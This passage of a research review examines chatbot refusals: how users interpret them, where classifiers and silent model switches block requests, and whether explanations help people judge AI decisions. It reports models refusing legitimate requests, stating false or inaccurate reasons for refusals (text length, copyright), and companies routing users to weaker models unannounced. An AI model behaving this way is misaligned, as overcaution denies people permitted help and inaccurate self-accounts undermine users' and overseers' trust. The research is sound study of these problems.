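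Her preference conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' finding that people mind partial compliance least, but a difference in experience could explain this. Zheng's participants saw each kind of refusal once, in someone else's conversation, while she had talked to chatbots for a long time about things that mattered to her. People may like disguised refusals until they learn to recognize them, and then may start to suspect ordinary answers too. One interview can't establish this, but a longer experiment could test it.

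Some users changed their minds later. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that the advice had been right. The woman who preferred blunt refusals avoided the American crisis line, 988, because she feared for her privacy and knew that a call can lead to a police visit. The same referral can be good advice for one person and useless to another, and the chatbot may not have enough information to distinguish them.

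The professionals rated a set of example refusals slightly more favourably than the users did, with an average of 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so both averages are probably too low for refusals in general. Several professionals thought that sending people to human help was the safest course, though one warned that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help them.

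A user who reads a chatbot's reply as a response to them personally may be misreading it. In California, for example, a law called SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A referral may therefore result from a legal requirement that applies to everyone who writes something similar.

Users' beliefs about why a chatbot refused affect what they do next. The user who discussed prayer switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini after being refused. Switching makes sense if the refusal came from one company's policy, but not if every company declines the request. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use votes from the site that Pasch studied to model how refusals affect which chatbot people choose and whether they make risky requests.

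### Theories about removed posts

Social media users have been guessing at the reasons for unexplained blocks for much longer. In 2018, Sarah Myers West published a survey of 519 people who had experienced content moderation, such as a removed post or a suspended account. Many had come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. Some blamed other users for reporting them, and others suspected the company of political bias.

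These theories concern the component and its motives, as the chatbot users' theories did. They may be right, since platforms do act on user reports and moderators can be biased. But people whose posts vanish can rarely test one theory against another, and the theories call for different responses. Someone who blames a hostile campaign may post the same thing again, while someone who suspects a banned word will rephrase it. The respondents chose to report their experiences, so they were probably angrier than most people whose posts disappear.

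In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. On Reddit, volunteer moderators and automated tools enforce each community's rules. About 37% of the users did not understand why their post was removed, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

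Perceived fairness has the same weakness as satisfaction, because an explanation could make wrongful removals seem fair too. In a second study that year, Jhaver and colleagues therefore looked at what people did. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from human moderators.

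This is some of the best evidence that a stated reason can improve behaviour. Many of the explanations told people about the community's norms, which they needed to know to avoid another removal. But the study was observational. Moderators decided who got an explanation, and they may have explained removals more often to newcomers who had made an honest mistake and would have improved anyway. Fewer removals also show only that people learned to follow the rules as moderators applied them, since someone who learns to avoid a badly designed filter will have fewer posts removed too.

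Chatbot users could learn from the reasons for refusals in the same way if those reasons were specific enough. "I can't help with that" gives them nothing to apply to the next request, and the two reasons given in Nahar and colleagues' experiment wouldn't have helped much more.

### What a robot's reply teaches about the rule

People also learn rules from what a machine is willing to do. In 2019 the roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams showed how this can go wrong by accident, through a robot that asks a harmless-looking question. Suppose someone tells a robot to smash a laptop, and there are two in the room. In many robots that understand speech, the steps run in this order:

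1. The language system looks for the object that the command refers to.
2. It finds two candidates and asks which one the person means.
3. Once it has the answer, another part of the robot considers whether the action is allowed.

Jackson and Williams found that a robot's clarifying questions made people misjudge what it was prepared to do. When a robot told to smash something asks "which one?", it implies that it would smash either object, even if it would have refused later. Such questions also weakened people's sense that the action was wrong in that situation. This happened because the robot asked for clarification before deciding whether to refuse, and listeners had no way of knowing that.

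Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that what a chatbot did strongly predicted what participants thought was ethically appropriate, even after accounting for motive. If people judge what is appropriate partly by what the machine does, they are poorly placed to notice when it applies the wrong standard.

In another 2019 experiment, Jackson, Williams and Ruchen Wen varied how strongly a robot objected to improper commands. Participants liked the robot less, and found it too harsh or too polite, when the strength of its objection did not match the seriousness of the command. Answering a request for something terrible with a mild "I'd rather not" may suggest that the act is a small matter, so a mild refusal is not necessarily the safer choice.

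Robots can also persuade people to back down. In a 2014 study, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had people order a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of cans, one of which it had just built. When the robot objected and showed signs of distress, people were less likely to make it finish the task and less comfortable giving the order. The protest worked even though only cans were at stake and the robot had no good reason to object, which makes it doubtful that people would sympathize only with justified refusals. Briggs and Scheutz raised ethical concerns about using displays of emotion to influence people.

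Several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before it refused, much as a therapist would. The man who had mentioned alcohol suggested that it restate what he seemed to be saying and ask whether that was right. Such a question could have prevented a false alarm in his case, but the robot's question misled people, which complicates the interviewees' request.

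Asking "Which laptop?" implies that the robot is willing to smash one, while "What do you need this for?" leaves open whether it will help at all. A system would avoid the robot's mistake if it checked whether any reading of a command is acceptable before asking for details. It would still have to rely on the person's stated purpose, which someone with a harmful motive can invent.

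## Whether the reason given for a refusal is the real one

The chatbot user who attributed a blunt refusal to a separate safety model had no way to check, but the guess was reasonable because developers' documents describe several points where a request can be blocked.

### Where a request can stop

| What stops or changes the request | What the user typically sees |
|---|---|
| The trained model | A refusal in the chat, with whatever reason the model writes |
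| A separate classifier | A notice or refusal code, sometimes after part of an answer has appeared |
| A restriction on the account | Slower replies or an error |
| A missing tool or a fault | An error, or a reply that the system can't do the task |
| A switch to another model | An answer from a different model, with or without a notice |

A trained model writes a refusal the same way it writes any other reply. Training teaches it which requests to refuse and how to word a refusal, but learning to give a plausible reason isn't the same as learning to report what triggered the refusal.

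A classifier, like the email assistant's safety filter, sorts text into categories such as safe and dangerous. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that when a classifier stops a request, the developer's program receives a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Both are blank if the refusal fits no named category. Users see this information only if the developer's app displays it.

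Even an accurate category can leave out part of the cause. Developers can have a second model try any request that the first one declines. If the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. The user may then read that the request could enable cyber harm, although the second model might have answered it if it had been available.

Other stops depend on the account's earlier requests. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an automated check may delay or withhold a reply. In an earlier version of that page, OpenAI explained that a run of risky-looking requests can trigger these checks on everything the account sends to certain models, even questions unrelated to security or biology. The notice reads "This request requires additional safety checks", which suggests that the request itself is the problem. An older notice said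 that the user's *conversations* had multiple flags for possible risk, which was more alarming but more accurate for users whose earlier requests had triggered the checks.

A person may see an error that someone else caused. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can suspend access to some of its models because of suspicious activity. If a developer's organization hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access, and its requests then return the error code "cyber_policy".

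A safety block can also look like a technical fault. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek labelled some content blocks as invalid requests, although the requests were correctly formatted. The accompanying message, "Content Exists Risk", gave a better clue, but a developer who trusted the label would have looked for a formatting mistake.

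### Triggers outside the user's message

Users who want to know what triggered a refusal will probably look first at the last thing they wrote, which can mislead them. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A block can therefore result from a web page the user has never seen. OpenAI also carries safety-relevant context from earlier ChatGPT conversations into later ones, because some requests look harmless on their own.

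The help page also shows how hard it is to tell whether a block was a mistake. Anthropic's classifiers catch a large fraction of biology questions that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and the company advises professional biologists not to rely on these models. Yet it lists biology among the areas with its lowest false alarm rates. These statements can all be true if a block counts as correct whenever the question falls within the restricted area, even when the biologist's purpose is good.

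### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch became obvious only to users who asked. The following month, OpenAI (2025) described using the system for conversations that showed signs of acute distress. These users received an answer, so they had little reason to suspect an intervention.

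In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic sent some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. The company had disclosed the switch in a 319-page safety document. After researchers objected, it apologized and said it would make the switch visible.

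Like partial compliance, a silent switch can make a poor answer look like the model's best effort. Anthropic defended the restriction by citing both its ban on using its models to build competing AI systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries. Its developer guide's entry for this category mentions only the ban.

The Claude apps now show a notice when a conversation switches models and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back, even if nothing in the later messages would trigger a block.

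OpenAI has also made some switches easier to see. Its *Cyber Safety* page shows that at one stage only a test version of its coding program, Codex, notified users when a request had gone to a different model. Other versions were due to follow within days. For GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026, users waiting for an extra safety check can retry with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI says Codex and ChatGPT will not switch models silently "through this control". That promise doesn't cover the routing of emotional conversations.

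### Who takes the blame

When the model itself refuses, its wording also suggests who is responsible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the 3,200 responses, 77% were refusals and 21% complied at least partly. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter returned an error instead of a reply. Another AI model then sorted the refusals by stated reason, and its labels matched those of human coders on 72 of 77 test refusals.

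| Type of reason | Share of refusals | Invented example | Where the responsibility seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "That would hurt someone" | With the user, for asking |
| Bare (no reason) | 23% | "I can't help with that" | Unclear |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow this" | With the company's rules |
| Capacity | 1% | "I can't open that file" | With the system's limits |

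In an ethics-based refusal, the model presents the judgement as its own, while in a policy-based one it cites outside rules. Both can have the same cause, because a company's policy shapes the training that teaches a model to call a request harmful. Li and colleagues, who acknowledge this overlap, classified refusals by what the model said, so their percentages don't show how often ethics, policy or inability was the actual cause.

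How a model words a refusal seems to depend heavily on its training. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. Both received the same 200 requests, so it seems more likely that they had learned to phrase refusals differently than that they refused for such different causes.

Refusals that cite inability would surely be more common for ordinary office tasks, where files go missing and tools fail. Companies also have an incentive to have their models blame inability, because voters on Chatbot Arena punished technical refusals less than ethical ones. The 1% share suggests that models rarely blame inability, at least when refusing plainly harmful requests.

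Blaming the user can itself do harm. About 40% of the model's refusals concerning suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people who make such requests may already feel ashamed, although they did not test how anyone reacted.

### Refusals that blamed length

Dai and colleagues came closer to testing whether a stated reason was true. They built AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records which pages they refuse to repeat. In the first run with GPT-4.1, the stated reason for 103 of the 166 refusals was that the text was too long.

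Shortening the text can test whether length was the real reason for a refusal. In later runs, the researchers cut refused texts to 19,000 characters, roughly the median length of the pages, and tried again. GPT-4.1 repeated some of the shortened texts but refused others again, still citing length.

Length can't fully explain the refusals. About half of the pages were longer than 19,000 characters, so even if all 103 refusals in the first run had been for pages in that half, GPT-4.1 would have cited length in refusing only about 7% of those pages. In August 2025, it called the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat. That page was longer than about 97% of the others, but Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

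The subject may have been the real cause, since GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures. But pages about presidents also tend to be long, and length may matter only when the subject is sensitive. Refusals also vary by chance. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat the page on anti-abortion movements, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. It never refused a page about skilled workers in 100 attempts. One refusal of a shortened text is therefore weak evidence about the real cause.

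A stronger test would use short and long texts on both sensitive and neutral subjects, with many attempts at each. This could show which features of a request lead to refusals, but it wouldn't show which part of the system responds to them.

A stated reason can also be the actual cause of a refusal even if it's a bad justification. The GPT models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows people to copy its text. If a model has wrongly learned to treat such text as protected, copyright is the real reason it refuses, and the refusal is a mistake.

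Users can ask a chatbot why it refused. Anthropic blocks requests for a model's word-for-word reasoning but allows ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" The model gives the answer, but a different component may have stopped the request. Dai and colleagues gave the same pages to GPT-5 and to OpenAI's moderation tool, which is a separate classifier. The tool flagged 5.2% of the pages on subjects politically sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them. If the tool blocked one of these pages and a user asked GPT-5 why, the model would usually be explaining a decision it would not have made.

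### Predicting their own refusals

A model's account of itself would be more credible if it could at least say in advance what it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this with 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings:

1. The model read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.
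2. In a fresh conversation, with no record of the prediction, the model received the same request and responded.
3. Gondil compared the prediction with the response.

The table shows how often the predictions were right. Borderline requests are those that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused.

| Model | All requests | Borderline, mostly answered | Borderline, mostly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
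| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The borderline scores are less impressive than they look. The model generally refused a borderline request once or twice in three attempts, so someone who always predicted the more common response to each request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that, Llama did worse on one group, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

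Confidence ratings helped with some models but not others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a prediction the highest rating, it was right 98.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave that rating to about 80% of its wrong predictions, so a user would have had no warning of most of its errors.

Accurate predictions don't show that a model knows *why* it refuses. It may base them only on how harmful the request looks, which a person could also judge. Gondil did not ask the models for reasons or compare their predictions with an outsider's.

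### Training a model to describe its own rules

Developers may be able to make these descriptions more accurate. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to make its stated rules and its behaviour agree:

1. The model writes two or three sentences about how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination.
2. Separately, without seeing that rule, it responds to a request of that type.
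3. A jury of AI judges scores how well the response fits the rule.
4. Training rewards agreement by changing the rules, the behaviour or both.

To test the rules, another AI model, Gemini, used them to write new requests that the first model should refuse or answer. Before training, the first model refused only 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After training that changed only the rules, it refused 92% of such requests and still answered 99% of the requests it was supposed to answer.

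In a second test, Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. Pres and colleagues measured the benefit of having the rules as:

gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the rules prevent every mistake, and 0 means they make no difference. The untrained model's rules scored −0.09, so Gemini did slightly better without them. After training, the model's rules scored 0.81, which would raise Gemini's accuracy to about 94% if it were 70% without rules.

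Training the behaviour to fit the rules cut the success rate of attacks in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to about 10%. The rules the model wrote after this training did not help Gemini predict the model's responses.

Models tended to settle on vague rules. A rule like "Be safe" fits almost any behaviour, just as "Stopped for your security" fits almost any intervention. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and used judges with different ethical outlooks, who were more likely to disagree about a vague rule.

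They tested the rules on another AI model, so it is unclear how much the rules would help people. A rule can also predict behaviour without naming its cause, as when the email user had noticed only that the assistant "stops emails about money".

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what influences a response. They trained models to say whether their answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a statement of the user's role. The training examples described the model's original behaviour, which shifted somewhat during training. In refusal cases where the original and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 63% of the time. So the model had learned to do more than repeat its training examples, but its explanations of its own behaviour were still wrong in over a third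 of these cases.

### Agreeing with the user and refusing anyway

Even when an AI model discusses a request thoughtfully, the discussion may have little to do with its decision to help or refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 versions of AI models on 1,290 invented requests for help with breaking a rule. Some of the rules were fair. In the other cases, the rule was indefensible, came from someone without the authority to make it or worked unfairly in practice, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates based on family status.

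The models refused 75.4% of requests in which the user had a good case for breaking the rule, compared with about 96% of requests involving fair rules. They still refused 59.6% of the requests with a good case that required no independently dangerous knowledge. Yet 57.5% of all responses to requests with a good case considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, as did more than half of the refusals.

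Grok-4 was the most willing to help. It helped with 58% of the good cases but also with 33.5% of the requests to break fair rules. Its d', which measures how well it separated the two kinds of request, was about 0.63, lower than the roughly 1.04 for all the models together.

Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. Every user asked for help doing the forbidden thing, so a response that suggested a formal complaint or a lawyer counted as a refusal, though many people would call it good advice. The 57.5% is also probably too high, because the AI judge that classified the responses found discussion of the rule's merits more often than human reviewers did.

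A tenant who reads two paragraphs about why a policy is unfair, followed by a refusal, may think a better argument would have changed the outcome. If the model refuses most requests to break rules, whatever their merits, the tenant has understood the discussion but not why the model refused. Similarly, someone who is told that a text is too long, shortens it and gets the same reply has understood the stated reason but not the actual one. Without independent evidence of the actual cause, a researcher who asked that person why the chatbot refused would mark "the text was too long" as correct.

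## Whether explanations help people tell right AI decisions from wrong ones

Most of the controlled evidence about explanations comes from experiments on AI advice, in which a system might recommend a drug or answer a physics question. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count separately how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. Refusals are harder to study this way because outsiders often can't establish why a commercial chatbot refused a request, and people may disagree about whether it should have.

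### How advice differs from an intervention

People who receive advice can ignore it and decide for themselves, but a driver can't ignore braking that has already happened. Advice also often agrees with what the person already thought, while an intervention nearly always contradicts them. The email user, for example, had decided to send the note before the assistant stopped it. Results from studies of advice are therefore most likely to apply to interventions when they come from cases where people's own first answer differed from the AI's.

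How often people accept an AI's advice is a poor guide to how often they will accept its interventions. Being stopped delays people or denies them something they wanted, and chatbot users voted heavily against refusals. An explanation's effect on whether people can spot a mistake should carry over better from advice to interventions, because in both cases people have to compare a stated reason with what they know. An intervention is most like advice when a software agent pauses for approval, since the user can read the reason and decide either way. Emergency braking is less like advice because it leaves no time to weigh a reason.

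Some researchers have studied explanations of actual interventions, but they tend to measure only acceptance. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people found explained content removals more trustworthy and acceptable when humans and AI had decided together than when humans had made the same decisions alone.

### Medical students and a fallible adviser

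*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that explanations persuade people of both right and wrong advice. The researchers recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a hospital in Wuhan, China, who had medical training but were not AI specialists. Each student saw 15 patient cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions across the group. For each case, students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw a recommendation from the AI model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half the students also saw the AI's medical reasoning. Students earned more for putting more points on the correct drug.

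The AI was right in about 73% of cases, while the students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help. The average number of points on the correct drug after the advice was:

| AI's recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The second row is low partly because students often got those questions wrong on their own. Splitting the cases by the student's first choice shows the effect more clearly:

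| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to interventions because they cover cases where the student and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Explanations moved students about 14 points towards the AI's view in both rows, whether the AI was right or wrong, so their effect was almost entirely to inflate trust.

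Khanna and colleagues explain it with a version of Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability the student first gave the recommended drug, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, then:

probability afterwards = pμw ÷ [pμw + (1 − p)(1 − μ) ÷ 4]

Without an explanation, w is 1, and a persuasive explanation raises it. If μ is 0.73, a student who starts at 30% should move to 82% when w is 1, but will move to 90% if the explanation doubles w. One assumption of the model is that explanations are, on average, equally persuasive for right and wrong recommendations, because the AI writes them to fit its own conclusion. A human adviser, by contrast, may hesitate when unsure, which gives the listener a clue.

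The same equation also shows how accurate students must have believed the AI to be. With explanations, students behaved as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%, so explanations added only three or four percentage points to an existing overestimate.

Students were also more certain of their answers after reading an explanation, even when the AI was wrong. Those who knew more medicine but were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most from its errors, at 12.4 points. A confident-sounding explanation can therefore do the most harm to people who would otherwise have been well equipped to catch the mistake.

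Half the students saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this made explanations more harmful when the AI was wrong, because explanations lowered students' results by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single recommendation. Both estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion, and the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that showing probabilities protects people from persuasive explanations.

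### Why average effects mislead

Explanations still improved the students' results by 3.3 points overall, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, the overall gain would depend on how often the AI was right:

| How often the AI is right | Overall effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points |
| 73% | +3.3 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 30% | −1.5 points |

The break-even point is about 44%. A meta-analysis, which pools many experiments into one average effect, is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates right recommendations from wrong ones. The table also gives equal weight to all errors, though a safety filter's errors are rarely equally serious.

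Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is highly confident. This could work if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But when the AI is confident and wrong, the rule will show an explanation in a case where it does harm.

### Plausible arguments for wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

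The study had five groups of about 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second saw the reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, written by a second model. That model was given only the question and the answer, and was instructed to defend the answer whether it was right or wrong. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

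| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People in all four groups with explanations did this better than those who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the trace raised acceptance only of right ones. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement.

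They may have been only slightly better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, or no better. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of up to roughly 14 points between two groups could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests. The experiment is therefore equally weak evidence for inflated trust and for any ranking of the explanations.

Participants who found the explanations helpful accepted more of the AI's answers but judged them less accurately. After each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. Those who found the trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. Those who did not find it helpful accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

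People also rated the one-sided argument helpful more often than the trace (83% of cases versus 56.5%), although the model that wrote the argument had no information about how the first model reached its answer. The trace may not describe that reasoning accurately either, but it came from the model that gave the answer. A clear stated reason can seem like a better guide to why an AI gave an answer than evidence more closely connected to how it did so.

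In a larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), 559 people solved ten reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer trusted the system more and enjoyed using it more than people who saw only answers, but they performed no better. The analysis linked people's overestimation to how appealing they found the system, not to how much they trusted it. This fits the idea that people mistake ease of reading for understanding.

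### Older findings and a possible mechanism

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was correct, as Palod and colleagues note. The explanations in that earlier research mostly highlighted parts of an image or listed the facts behind a prediction. Language models can now easily write a fluent paragraph defending almost anything.

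Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychological steps between reading an explanation and making a mistake. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be right only half the time, and could then change their answer. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate.

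On average, participants abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about once in the twelve tasks, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Afterwards they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The analysis found several links between finding the AI transparent and following its wrong advice:

| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| Through seeing the AI as more competent | +0.211 |
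| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Remaining direct link | −0.255 |
| Total | +0.173 |

By this account, transparency helps people catch errors, but it also makes them see the AI as competent and responsible for the outcome, and this outweighs the benefit. The total link with following right advice was +0.174, almost the same as for wrong advice. People who found the AI transparent were more willing to switch to its answer whether it was right or wrong.

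The experiment shows that people who felt the AI was transparent relied on it more, but it gives little evidence that explanations caused mistakes. The evidence is weakest for the first step, from explanations to transparency. The table compares people by how transparent they *felt* the AI was, not by whether they had seen explanations. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after they had finished, so those who had followed it may have called it competent to justify their choices.

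### Explanations with no content

If a feeling of understanding is enough to make people accept a decision, an explanation may persuade them without giving any information about the case. An empty explanation like this, such as "Stopped for your security", has the form of a reason but reads the same whether the decision is right or wrong, so it can't help people tell which it is. At most, it can change how willing people are to accept decisions, or make them stop and think.

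Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, suspected something like this happened in their own experiment. They asked 218 people in Germany to rate how well six job applicants suited a position, using each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each score.

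The researchers had designed the charts so that people could spot the errors. For example, one applicant had above-average grades and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering their score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate, though they made people feel they understood the algorithm better.

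Participants still noticed some of the errors. Across both groups, their ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points and from the accurate scores by 15.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation mattered more than what it contained, and cite a 2019 paper by Malin Eiband and colleagues in support. They also cite research in which even nonsensical explanations led people to trust inaccurate systems. But each of their own charts gave five specific, mostly unfavourable judgements of an applicant, and people may have believed those judgements. A third group shown a meaningless chart would have helped to distinguish the two possibilities.

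People may also fail to notice that a specific explanation is false. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated chatbot replies with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than replies with genuine ones. Users of a real system rarely see two explanations of the same decision side by side.

False explanations can do more harm when someone writes them to deceive. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had nearly 600 people judge true and fake news headlines, then gave them feedback from an accurate or a deceptive AI. They report that deceptive explanations amplified misinformation. In the car experiments, wrong explanations contradicted what people could see on the road and so made them doubt good driving, but people reading a headline have much less to check an explanation against.

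### When checking is easier than doing the task

That difference is central to the best evidence that explanations can help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington noticed that many experiments used explanations that were as hard to check as the task itself. If people must read a passage to check an AI's summary of it, they might as well do the whole job themselves or accept the summary without checking it.

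Their 2023 experiments used mazes, as Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes. An AI named the exit, and online workers decided whether to accept its answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of these:

- written turn-by-turn directions
- the maze with the AI's whole route in red
- the route in red, stopping where it hit a wall
- the route in red up to the wall and blue after it

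The written directions didn't reduce overreliance (accepting wrong answers) in mazes of any difficulty. Following them took as much work as solving the maze. Highlighting reduced overreliance when it showed that the route crossed a wall, and the two-colour version worked best. The effect was largest in the hardest mazes. In easy mazes no explanation helped, because people could solve those themselves.

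Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits. People don't accept wrong answers just because explanations dazzle them. They decide, perhaps without thinking about it much, whether checking is worth the trouble. In simplified form, it is worth checking when:

P(AI is wrong) × P(the check reveals the error) × cost of accepting the error > effort of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, a check catches nine errors in ten, and each undetected error wastes ten minutes. A check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Spending three minutes following written directions would be too long, but a glance at a coloured route would be well worth it.

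Two further experiments support the account. In one, workers had to trade the AI's help against pay. They valued the help more when the maze was harder, and they preferred simple explanations to complex ones. In the other, overreliance fell when a correct answer earned a bonus.

By the same calculation, if only one in a hundred of a safety system's stops is mistaken, checking a stop in the example is worth about five seconds. People who no longer read a reliable filter's explanations may therefore be using their time sensibly, even though they will miss its rare mistakes.

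Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because anyone can see a wall. Most explanations don't mark where they go wrong. The program that changed the route's colour could do this only because it had the wall locations, and a real system with that information could have corrected its own answer.

### Reasons that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) make a broader version of the argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They review earlier experiments, grouping them by whether explanations improved decisions, and ask when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They argue that explanations rarely achieve this unless they help people verify the AI's answer, and that knowing how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

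When an agent intervenes, the explanation that best identifies the cause may not be the one that best helps the user decide whether the intervention was right. "The accountant's address differs by one letter from the one you used in May" is easy to verify, because the user can compare the two addresses and telephone the accountant. "Our model rated this message as high risk" may describe the actual cause more accurately, but it gives the user nothing to check.

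Linking to evidence is one way to make a reason easier to check. In a 2025 experiment that Palod and colleagues summarize, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did inconsistencies within an explanation.

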